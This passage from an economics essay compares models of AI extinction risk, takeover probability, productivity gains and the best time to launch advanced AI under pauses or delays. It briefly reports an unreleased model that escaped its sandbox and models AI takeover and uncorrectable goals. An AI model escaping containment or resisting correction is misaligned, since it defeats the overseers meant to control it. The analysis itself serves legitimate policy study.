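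The 97 percent figure is so high largely because never launching rules out a safer launch later. Bostrom's paper also gives a formula for launching after a delay, during which people keep dying at today's rate. Suppose the alternative is to launch in ten years, by which time safety researchers have removed all the risk. About 22 percent of people alive today would die before the launch, and the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch falls to about 21.5 percent. If the researchers only halve the risk in those ten years, the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent. If they make no progress, it stays at 97 percent.

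The "never" path also excludes slow medical progress. Suppose nobody builds superintelligence, but ordinary researchers find the same anti-ageing treatments in 30 years. Nearly half the people alive today would live to receive them, and the cut-off for launching now would be 51 percent. I don't think 30 years is likely, but a no-AI path lasting centuries needs some assumption about medicine, and assuming that it never improves is among the least plausible.

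Discounting has a similar effect, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At 3 percent a year, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, the cut-off falls to 44 percent even if the only alternative is never building advanced AI.

### A cut-off of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner also compare advanced AI with a world without it, and their main result is that a planner should refuse an immediate extinction risk above 0.28 percent. That is less than 1/300 of Bostrom's figure. Most of the difference comes from what they expect AI to do and how they value life.

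They organise the possible futures with four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂, meaning that machines make the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. After a takeover, its goals conflict with human survival from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still prove impossible to correct when circumstances change, with probability p₄. The total probability of doom is

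p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50 percent, this comes to 19 percent. They offer such figures only as illustrations and ask instead how much risk a planner should accept.

In their model, growth explodes only after a takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. They try growth rates from 5 to 40 percent a year and treat 20 to 30 percent as the likely range, based on how fast computing power has accumulated. The comparison path has no takeover, no extinction risk and growth of 1.75 percent. Their cut-off formula is the same as Jones's, with their measure of risk aversion in place of γ. Their results below assume 30 percent growth after a takeover and a 3 percent discount rate.

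| Utility curvature (γ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, the earliest acceptable date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

In the right-hand column, the planner accepts certain extinction because, with a 3 percent discount rate, anything that happens after 196 years counts for very little today, and a small gain in the meantime can outweigh it. The paper also considers a risk that builds up without limit as people consume more. With γ at 1.5, the planner never accepts AI under that risk.

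These cut-offs fall sharply once γ exceeds 1 because welfare then has a ceiling, and people in this model are already very close to it. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth no more than death. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that level would be less than a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. If I put Jones's six into the model's formula and change nothing else, the cut-off rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. I therefore wouldn't rely on the 0.28 percent figure, although the general lesson that γ matters enormously still holds.

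The comparison path matters much less here. Half a percentage point more growth without AI lowers the cut-off from 0.28 to 0.26 percent, and half a point less raises it to 0.31 percent. People this close to the ceiling have little to gain from any growth. AI also does not reduce mortality in the main model. This is the largest difference from Bostrom's model, in which longer life is the only benefit.

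The path is ambiguous because it represents both a world where transformative AI never arrives and one where it arrives but doesn't take over. Growiec and Prettner say elsewhere in the paper that growth would be faster in the second world, yet they assign both worlds 1.75 percent growth. If people could have transformative AI and stay in charge of it, a planner should compare a takeover with that better world and accept even less risk.

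They use a different comparison when they ask how much society should spend on safety. They assume that nobody can halt AI, so they compare risky AI with safe AI. With γ at 1, society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Because that figure measures the value of making AI safe, it can't be used to judge whether a world without AI would be better.

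### A bound that works in one direction

The case for using a no-AI path is that it is simple and sets an upper limit on how much AI could be worth. The analyst needs only a growth rate, a death rate and perhaps a background risk, and does not have to guess how far today's models will spread or how long a pause will last. If every realistic alternative to fast AI is at least as good as having no AI, none of them could justify a higher cut-off than this path does. A planner with γ = 2 who expects only income gains and puts the extinction risk at 8 percent can then reject fast AI without working out the other paths.

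The bound doesn't help a planner who thinks the risk is 3 percent. That risk is below the 4.9 percent cut-off, but it may be well above the cut-off that applies when the alternative is a short delay, so the planner still has to build the slower-AI path. The bound doesn't hold if the realistic alternative is worse than no AI, as when a rival would otherwise build a more dangerous system.

The main objection to this path is that people already use AI, and an analyst can't assume that they don't. In October 2025, Jones put AI's productivity gains in software at 25 percent. Under a strict no-AI path, governments would have to make firms give up tools they have built their work around and make individuals delete models they have downloaded to their own computers. The path should include those costs, which a smooth 2 percent trend leaves out. An analyst can avoid this problem by defining advanced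 AI as something nobody has built yet, as Growiec and Prettner do. But then today's models remain in use on the comparison path, and the analyst has to estimate what people will do with them.

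## Building a path where today's models keep spreading

A frozen-frontier path suits a halt to training more capable models, but the analyst has to decide how much the halt would stop before putting numbers on the path.

### What a freeze leaves running

The harshest version is a freeze on use. Firms and households keep the AI tools they have but find no new uses for them, so AI's contribution to output stays where it is. Hardly anyone proposes this, though analysts assume it by accident when they add nothing for AI after the freeze date. A freeze on the frontier is milder, because more firms can adopt the same models and reorganise around them. A freeze on new training alone is milder still, because it also allows models to be improved after release.

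Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, sets out what would continue if only frontier training and development stopped. He imagines that developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems like Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra. People could then still

- fine-tune the models, with each team using perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year
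- improve harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions
- improve APIs, the interfaces through which other programs call a model
- set up new company structures and ways of working
- run data centres more efficiently, for example by caching, which means storing results so that the model doesn't have to compute them again.

Guthmann asks how much such a halt would slow growth in output and capabilities over one year, five years or longer. He offers no estimate and says he hasn't seen great analysis of the question.

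The fine-tuning allowance looks small, but developers could achieve more with it each year as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, the central figure that Bengio and colleagues report, a hundredth of the original compute would be enough to match the original training run after a little over four years. Efficiency may improve more slowly for fine-tuning than for full training runs, so it would probably take longer. Even so, a path built on Guthmann's list needs to include rising capabilities, and after five years it may look more like slow frontier progress than a freeze.

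The date of the freeze determines both which models people have and how far adoption has spread. Economists who measured time savings with ChatGPT in 2023 were in effect describing a frontier frozen in 2023. A halt in October 2026 would leave people with much better models and three more years of practice. Guthmann also considers waiting a year for an open model to reach the level of Fable or Astra. The public would then get the same open model, but after another year of adoption and probably with better closed models on sale alongside it.

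At any time, AI companies also hold models they haven't released, such as the one that escaped its sandbox before OpenAI's August pause. If a halt forbids training but lets companies sell what they have finished, the path should start from the best finished model and give it a release date. If the halt also forbids new releases, the path starts from what customers can already use. Companies might still run their unreleased models in-house, and everyone else would benefit from those models only through the resulting products and research.

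Guthmann assumes the weights are published, which removes this problem but creates another, because anyone could then run the models and strip out their safeguards. The path's extinction risk might therefore change along with its growth.

### From faster tasks to national output

Economists usually estimate the effect of existing AI by adding up its effects on individual tasks. The standard version comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which uses total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. By Hulten's theorem, when a task gets cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the cost saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy.

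Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, adds a term for how quickly firms adopt the technology. The gain by year t is then:

TFP gain = share of the economy in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × adoption by year t

Acemoglu's inputs go in as follows.

1. Tasks that AI can affect make up 19.9 percent of the economy.
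2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27 percent, the average of a 14 percent gain in a customer-support experiment and a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment.
4. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4 percent.
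5. Adoption is complete after ten years, so the last term is 1.

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Output would rise somewhat more, because firms invest more when productivity goes up.

Every input is debatable. The 23 percent, for instance, comes from Svanberg and colleagues' work on computer vision, and the economics of language models may be quite different. Changing the inputs one at a time gives these results.

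| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI can affect 40% of the economy | 1.3% |
| Half of the affected tasks are worth automating | 1.4% |
| AI cuts labour costs by 40% | 0.98% |
| Firms are only halfway through adoption | 0.33% |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the result. Making all three upward changes gives 4.3 percent, more than six times Acemoglu's figure.

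The formula also shows which inputs each kind of freeze would let change. If governments froze use, all four would stay constant. If they strictly froze the frontier, adoption would rise while the other three stayed roughly constant. Under Guthmann's looser halt, cheaper computing would make more tasks worth automating, and better harnesses and fine-tuning would raise the cost saving and might let models do new tasks.

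Adoption usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the remaining firms run out. A simple version is

adoption = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − h)))

where h is the year in which adoption reaches half and k sets the speed. With h at 5 and k at 0.8, adoption rises from 2 percent at the start to 98 percent after ten years. Applied to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, this curve adds about 0.13 points to growth in the fifth and sixth years but only 0.01 points in the tenth. An analyst who spread the gain evenly would get the right total and the wrong timing, which matters to a planner who discounts the future.

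### What the published estimates hold fixed

Arnon's estimate, for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's formula with a larger affected share. Unlike Acemoglu, Arnon includes tasks where AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of the work, which is the main reason his affected share is 40 percent, about twice Acemoglu's. He keeps the 23 percent figure and starts with a labour cost saving of 25 percent, roughly the average across seven studies of AI at work. He estimates that TFP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.

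These figures can't serve as a frozen-frontier path, because Arnon assumes that AI keeps improving. In the projection, the labour cost saving rises from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and the share of the economy that AI affects grows from just under 10 percent to around 15 percent. If both stayed at their starting values and labour made up 57 percent of costs, full adoption would raise TFP by about 1.3 percent, roughly a third of Arnon's figure for 2075. This comparison overstates how much a freeze would reduce the TFP gain, because some of the growth in the affected share comes from industries such as software expanding faster than the rest of the economy, and that could continue even if AI stopped improving.

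Researchers at Anthropic came closer to modelling a freeze in November 2025. They had the company's model, Claude, estimate how long a professional would need, without AI, for the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations. The average estimate was about 90 minutes, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. The researchers weighted each task by its share of US wages and assumed that the whole economy would adopt current AI within ten years. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, would then grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. That corresponds to about 1.1 points of extra TFP growth a year, or 11 percent over the decade.

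The Anthropic researchers held both the models and people's skill in using them constant for ten years, and stressed that the result was not a prediction. Their figure is still about 17 times Acemoglu's. They counted every task they observed instead of applying his 23 percent filter, but assigned no gain to tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. They also used an 80 percent time saving where he used 27 percent. They could not see the time people spent checking or fixing Claude's work after the conversation ended.

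Some of the difference comes from how they added up the savings. The Anthropic researchers took the logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with it, so a task that became five times as fast counted as a gain of 161 percent. This assumes the task keeps its share of total spending even as it gets much cheaper. Suppose instead that a business needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI makes a tenth of the work five times as fast. Total working time falls by 8 percent, so output per hour rises by 8.7 percent, whereas the logarithmic method would give 17.5 percent. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the measurements for the jobs AI speeds up most.

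Anthropic has since cut its estimate by about half, to allow for tasks that Claude gets wrong. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, businesses using Claude through its API succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks under an hour and 45 percent of tasks over five hours. People using the Claude.ai chat did better on long tasks, probably because they could correct the model as they went.

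*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a higher figure for the gain from language models, about 20 percent over ten years. It multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent. The productivity effect is extrapolated from experiments with successive models, which assumes that frontier models keep improving. The calculation also omits whether firms would find it worthwhile to automate. Multiplying by Acemoglu's 23 percent would reduce the gain to 4.6 percent.

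Even that is probably too high. Costs can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the 175.1 percent must be a rise in output per hour, which is the same as a 64 percent cut in time per unit of output. If the cost saving is 64 percent, the formula gives about 1.7 percent.

| Estimate | Does AI keep improving? | How much adoption? | TFP gain over about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | No, savings come from early experiments | 23% of affected tasks | 0.66% |
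| Arnon | Yes | 23% of affected tasks at first, phased in gradually | 1.5% |
| Anthropic, original | No | Every task observed | 11% |
| Anthropic, after counting failures | No | Every task observed | Roughly 5–6% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Yes | All affected tasks | 20% |

Newer models have since surpassed those used in all these measurements. The writing experiment in Acemoglu's average used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Arnon's seven studies include that experiment, two studies of an early version of GitHub's Copilot coding assistant, and one of GPT-4. The Anthropic researchers tested Claude's time estimates with Sonnet 4.5, which is older than Fable. The measured cost savings are therefore likely to be too low for many tasks for a freeze in late 2026. The economy-wide estimates aren't necessarily too low, because they also depend on how many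 firms use AI and how much they benefit from it.

### Adoption and output so far

In the second half of 2024, 26.4 percent of US workers used generative AI at work, according to survey data that Arnon cites. He compares this with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using within ten years of its mass-market launch. AI was spreading somewhat faster at the same stage. The survey figure is two years old, so a path that starts in late 2026 needs a higher starting point.

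The share of workers who use AI is also the wrong quantity to put into the formula. That share includes anyone who asks a chatbot to reword an email, but the adoption term means the share of profitable uses that firms have put into practice. Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a commodity trading firm, distinguish deployment, when firms give workers the tools, from adoption, when firms redesign work to benefit from them. They argue that deployment is now far ahead of adoption. Using the deployment figure would place today's economy too far along the S-curve and leave too little growth for the years after the freeze.

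Experiments show how time savings can get lost inside a firm. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, describes a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Those who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email and finished shared documents faster, but spent as long in meetings as before. Workers could change how they wrote emails without involving anyone else, but cutting meetings would have required their colleagues to change too.

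People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Rinehart describes a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The trial was small and used early-2025 tools, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The developers' error is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they save.

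Company data from 2026 support the same conclusion. Bove (2026), *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, describes a March survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 750 executives reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The researchers thought some of the output had yet to arrive. Bove also describes a study of 200 employees at a technology company, which found that people saved time but often filled it with other work.

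US labour productivity has grown solidly, while TFP has grown little since a surge after the pandemic. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco take this to mean that individuals are working faster but the workforce as a whole has not necessarily become more efficient. They note that labour productivity also sped up before TFP did in the mid-1990s, and that the internet's full benefits showed up in the data several years later.

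Verschuere and Cameron are more optimistic. They find that the sectors most exposed to AI are already 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, and that exposure accounts for about 70 percent of the differences in productivity gains between sectors. But finance and information technology differ from construction in many ways besides AI, so much of the gap could have other causes. Verschuere and Cameron disclose that their firm could gain if AI-related assets rise in value.

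The evidence fits a path on which measured gains are small for the first few years and larger later. It doesn't show how much larger, and while gains are still small, it is hard to tell whether they will grow later or stay small.

### Why RAND's Tool World is not a freeze

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two futures that readers could easily mistake for one where frontier AI stops improving and one where it keeps improving. In Tool World, AI helps people work but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job without supervision, and firms can make as many copies of them as their hardware will run.

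Both worlds use the same basic equation:

output = capital^0.35 × (technology × effective labour)^0.65

In Tool World, effective labour is the number of human workers. Agent World adds AI agents, each of which does the work of between one and ten people. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware firms have bought, and the price of that hardware falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor. Technology advances through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. AI tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive in Tool World, while agents in Agent World also do research by themselves.

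Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 and drew the uncertain inputs at random each time. Growth averaged 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The gap between the two AI worlds had a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6.

On average, the Agent World economy is about 3.6 times the size of the Tool World economy by 2045. At the median gap, it would be only about 65 percent larger. The mean is higher because growth explodes in a few simulations. In 2 percent of simulations, Tool World grows faster. The result depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run. Sytsma calls this input highly speculative and varies it by a factor of 1,000. He also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems and that the transition costs nothing.

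Tool World limits what AI may do without a person but lets developers keep building better AI. Sytsma describes it as a continuation of current development, with powerful but narrow systems. On a frozen-frontier path, developers stop building more capable models, but firms can go on using today's coding agents with as little supervision as they like. Tool World could therefore be richer than a frozen-frontier path if better tools matter most, or poorer if autonomy does. Tool World is the closer match to the ban on autonomous agents described earlier.

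Tool World's extra 0.2 points doesn't measure diffusion either, because in Sytsma's equations AI tools raise output only by helping researchers make discoveries. An accountant who uses AI to finish a report in half the time adds nothing to output in those equations. Acemoglu's formula counts the accountant's time savings but has no term for discoveries. Sytsma notes that his 0.2 points is close to Acemoglu's estimates, but the two figures measure different benefits, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right. If both were right, an analyst could roughly add them together.

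### Why the gains fade

Once every firm that can profit from a fixed set of tools has adopted them, the economy stays richer than it would have been, but the gap stops growing. Arnon's projection follows this pattern even though AI keeps improving in it. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 points in 2027 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The boost falls to around 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s and eventually to just under 0.04. That remainder persists because AI enlarges industries whose productivity was already growing faster than average.

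Rinehart uses comparisons from Baily and colleagues to explain when a technology's effect lasts. A technology like the light bulb raises output per hour as it spreads and then adds nothing more to growth. One like the electric dynamo has a larger and longer effect because firms have to redesign production around it. One like the microscope improves research and might raise growth permanently. Rinehart thinks generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

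If today's models spread as slowly as dynamos did, a frozen-frontier path could keep improving for a long time. American manufacturers began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but it overtook steam only around 1920, and the transition took until the 1940s. The usual estimates end the gains from diffusion after ten years, so they would miss most of a transition like that.

If today's models are like microscopes, their long-run effect depends on whether ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose frozen models give every researcher a one-time, permanent 50 percent increase in productivity. Discoveries speed up at first, but researchers then reach the harder problems sooner, and in growth models like Sytsma's, growth gradually returns towards its old rate. Research capacity would have to keep expanding for growth to stay higher. Firms could expand it somewhat by running more copies of the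 frozen models on cheaper hardware, provided the models could do useful research without much human help.

### How much a freeze would give up

Verschuere and Cameron's work supports the view that freezing frontier AI would preserve most of its near-term benefits, though they don't discuss a freeze. They estimate that AI can eventually automate about 12 percent of work in construction, 68 percent in information, technology and finance, and 75 percent in customer service. In their view, these shares won't rise as models improve, because physical work, regulation and personal relationships limit what can be automated. They write that the speed at which AI becomes able to do new tasks "bears least on near-term outcomes". They forecast that AI will add about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years and $2 trillion in the longer term, so three-quarters of the gain would come in the first five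 years.

Today's models may not be able to reach even a fixed ceiling. The ceiling for banking is 68 percent of the work, but AI cannot yet automate that much, and a model that fails at more than half of its longest tasks may never do so without further training. The 12 percent ceiling for construction could also move if better AI led to better robots. Verschuere and Cameron's argument is stronger for the next few years, because many firms have yet to make good use of the AI they already have.

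Jones's argument about weak links also supports the view that a freeze would reduce output only slightly at first. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest paper, recounts one of his illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19 percent over decades. On those numbers, a freeze would forgo at most that 19 percent gain, however good the missing models would have been at office work.

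But someone who thinks AI's effect on growth will be modest can expect a freeze to do little economic damage and still lose most of AI's benefit. If today's models would eventually raise output by about 11 percent, as Anthropic's original estimate roughly implies, a freeze would keep more than half of Jones's 19 percent gain. If they would raise it by 1.3 percent, the frozen version of Arnon's estimate, a freeze would keep about a fifteenth.

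The experiments suggest that better models make a difference. Rinehart reports that law students who used GPT-4 in 2023 worked faster, but that their legal reasoning improved only slightly and unevenly. In a trial published in April 2026, students used either an early reasoning model or a system that looks up legal sources. Their productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent on five of six tasks, and quality improved on at least four. The reasoning model deepened the analysis, while the look-up system reduced invented citations. A halt to training would have prevented the deeper analysis, but engineers could still have achieved much of the reduction in invented citations with existing models.

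The share of AI's gains that remains under a freeze also depends on the year in which the two paths are compared. Suppose better models would have raised the cost saving steadily from 25 to 50 percent over ten years, and firms adopt AI at the same speed either way. The frozen path then has 77 percent of the fast path's gain from AI after three years, and half after ten. If better models were also easier to adopt, because they needed less supervision and reorganisation, the frozen path would fall behind sooner.

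*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects to estimates of this kind because Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important channels. For a growth-versus-risk model, the most serious omission is probably medicine. Conversable Economist notes Jones's suggestion that AI-based research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. The task-based estimates don't count that, and in Jones's model a lower death rate can be worth far more than faster income growth. A freeze that kept nearly all the gains in office productivity could still cause large losses if only better models would find the cures. The losses would be much smaller if researchers could find them with today's models, but no economist has yet put a credible number on that.

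## Building a path that reaches the same frontier later

On a delayed-frontier path, people still get any cures that only better models can find, but some years later, too late for those who die in the meantime. The delay also gives safety researchers more time to make AI less likely to kill everyone. To build this path, the analyst has to value the years spent waiting and estimate the risk that remains when the better models arrive.

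### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose AI arrives d years late. Welfare on the delayed path is

U(delay) = W + (1 − δ_d) × A

W is the welfare people get while they wait. A is the welfare they get from everything after AI arrives, provided nobody dies, with both amounts discounted to today. δ_d is the extinction risk at the later date. Launching now is worth (1 − δ_0) × U(with AI), where δ_0 is today's risk. The planner should wait if U(delay) is larger, which after rearranging means

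δ_0 × U(with AI) − δ_d × A > U(with AI) − (W + A)

The left side is how much waiting reduces the expected loss from extinction, and the right side is how much would be lost by waiting if AI were perfectly safe.

In Jones's model with γ at 2, suppose consumption grows at 2 percent a year during a five-year delay and at 10 percent afterwards. W is then 28.8 and A is 309.9, so a delay that made AI safe would be worth 338.6, compared with 341.7 for launching safe AI now. The delay lowers welfare by 3 units, or less than 1 percent, although it leaves people a third poorer in every later year than they would have been. The loss is small because people are already close to the ceiling on utility. If AI also halves the death rate, the same delay lowers welfare by 14 units, because people go on dying at the old rate for five more years.

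The break-even risk is the value of δ_d at which the two sides are equal. Waiting five years is worthwhile only if the risk ends up below that value.

| Risk if launched now | Break-even risk in five years, mortality unchanged | Break-even risk in five years, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | No risk is low enough |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 7.6% |

With mortality unchanged, a planner who faces a 5 percent risk needs it to fall by only half a percentage point in five years. With mortality halved, it has to fall by almost three points. At 10 percent with mortality unchanged, waiting pays even if researchers achieve nothing, since people at least get five ordinary years before the gamble. (The table only ranks two launch dates. With mortality unchanged, this planner would rather never launch than accept either 5 or 10 percent now.)

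The diffusion of existing models also produces gains during the delay. If it kept growth at 3 percent instead of 2 percent over the five years, the loss from the delay would fall from 3.0 to 2.6 units, with mortality unchanged. An analyst who leaves out these gains overstates the loss from every delay.

### A later start, a slower climb or a partial catch-up

"Five years later" is only a full description if every milestone slips by the same amount. It may not. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 today and would rise by 10 points a year at full speed. Developers could slow down in at least three ways:

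- They stop for a year and then continue at 10 points a year, which shifts the whole curve.
- They never stop but progress at 8 points a year, which makes the slope gentler.
- They stop for a year, progress at 12 points a year for two years because they have better chips and algorithms to use, and then return to 10. This is a delay with partial catch-up.

| Path | Reaches 140 | Reaches 180 |
|---|---|---|
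| Full speed | Year 4 | Year 8 |
| Shifted curve | Year 5 | Year 9 |
| Gentler slope | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| Partial catch-up | Year 4.6 | Year 8.6 |

The shifted curve and the gentler slope both reach 140 a year late, but by 180 the gentler slope is more than a year late, while the shifted curve is still one year late. An analyst who models a slower pace as a one-year delay will therefore understate the delay to everything beyond the first milestone. Researchers also spend the whole extra year with today's systems on the shifted curve, whereas on the gentler slope they spend a little longer with every system, including those just below the dangerous level.

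Catch-up shortens the delay a pause causes. In the example, people lose only 0.6 years of benefits from a one-year stop, but safety researchers also gain only 0.6 extra years before the system reaches 140. Catch-up can be nearly complete, as in Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. In the formula, the analyst should use the delay that remains after catch-up for both safety research and lost growth, rather than counting the full pause for safety research and only part of it for lost growth.

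Catch-up can also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms improve during a pause, developers may make explosive advances when it ends, leaving society less chance to learn from weaker systems first. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* also lists such a hardware overhang as something that could raise AI risk. A path with strong catch-up may therefore need a higher δ_d than one where progress resumes at its old speed.

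Without catch-up growth, the loss of output from a delay is permanent. If growth stayed at the averages from Sytsma's simulations, an economy that moved from Tool World to Agent World five years late would be 17 percent smaller in every later year than if it had moved on time.

### Whether the end date moves too

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord examines a shifted curve by asking what would happen if all kinds of progress, from science to social norms, jumped ahead by a year. He shows that the value of this jump depends on what eventually ends humanity, even though life generally gets better over time and people would seem to be better off in every later year.

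His argument also works in reverse, for a delay. Suppose humanity has five years left, with welfare of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a one-year delay makes people live through the first year twice. If an asteroid will kill everyone on a fixed date, the repeated year replaces the best one, and they get 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 11 instead of 15. If they will die from something that progress itself produces, such as a weapon not yet invented, the end also comes a year later. They then gain an extra year at the lowest level and get 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 16.

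Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He complains that defenders of faster progress rarely raise the question. The question doesn't come up in models that assume progress continues forever, because there is always more of the curve to bring forward.

In Jones's model, AI can cause extinction only when it arrives, so delaying AI also delays that risk. A planner facing a 10 percent risk therefore gains from waiting even if the risk stays the same. A constant background risk, such as an asteroid strike, remains during the delay and makes waiting less attractive, because people may die before they get the benefits. The slower path has to include both kinds of risk, and the analyst has to decide which of them the delay postpones.

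Two assumptions limit how far Ord's result applies to a pause in AI. He assumes that all progress shifts together, whereas a pause holds back AI while medicine, institutions and safety research continue. Ord calls such uneven changes differential progress and treats them as a separate question. He also gives future welfare full weight. A planner who discounts it may want faster progress even if the end also comes sooner, but Ord finds this justification troubling because it rests on impatience and neglects the people who lose at the end.

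### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's 97 percent threshold came from a now-or-never choice, whereas his timing models let people choose the launch date. In the simplest model, the death rate is 1 in 40 a year until the launch and 1 in 1,400 a year after a successful launch. Safety work reduces the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom looks for the date that gives people alive today the highest life expectancy.

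Waiting another year brings the risk down, but about 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. The best date comes when these two effects balance. In terms of the launch risk, people should launch as soon as it falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch, and s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, s is 0.105 and p* is 19 percent. If it falls by 50 percent a year, p* is 3.4 percent. The faster safety research progresses, the lower the risk people should hold out for.

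The same condition gives a break-even rate of risk reduction for each further year of waiting. At a risk of 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile while the risk is falling by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. At 5 percent, it must fall by 2.3 points a year, which is nearly half the remaining risk. Both rates are far higher than the half a point in five years that Jones's planner needed with mortality unchanged. Bostrom's launch would save almost everyone who would otherwise die of old age, so each year of waiting does much more harm.

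The table shows some of the waiting times that Bostrom reports, first without discounting and then with a 3 percent discount rate.

| Fall in risk per year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None / none | None / none | None / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | None / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
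| 50% | 7 months / 7.5 months | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls fast, the work is soon done, and if it hardly falls at all, there is little to wait for. (One published figure looks like a slip. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the undiscounted table repeats 14.3 years from the column for 80 percent, but Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

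Discounting lengthens the waits in this table, but it can shorten them if life after the launch is so much better that impatient people want it to start soon. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year and a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait is 11.3 years. It drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch is twice as good. If people are also mildly averse to gambling with their remaining lifespan, it rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

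An earlier model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, counts only the survival of humanity. Each year of waiting exposes everyone to a background risk of extinction that a safe superintelligence would remove. Binder's rule is to stop waiting when the chance of a safe launch is rising, in proportional terms, no faster than that background risk. If λ is the background risk per year, and the launch risk falls at the rate s, this means launching at a risk of

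λ / (λ + s)

The formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses humanity's chance of dying out instead of each person's chance of dying, which is much larger. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, and humanity's background risk of dying out is 0.1 percent a year. Binder's planner waits 29 years, until the launch risk is below 1 percent, while Bostrom's waits eight months. With the same beliefs about AI, their waits differ by a factor of more than 40 because Bostrom's planner counts ordinary deaths and Binder's doesn't.

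*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* suggests a simpler test. Delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is large relative to all other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology. Binder's rule shows that this test is incomplete, because if safety research achieves nothing, waiting only adds background risk, however dangerous AI is.

### Pausing before or after AI is capable

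Researchers may learn more in a year with a finished system than in several years without one. Bostrom's more detailed model therefore splits the wait into Phase 1, before anyone can build superintelligence, and Phase 2, when developers could launch it but hold back.

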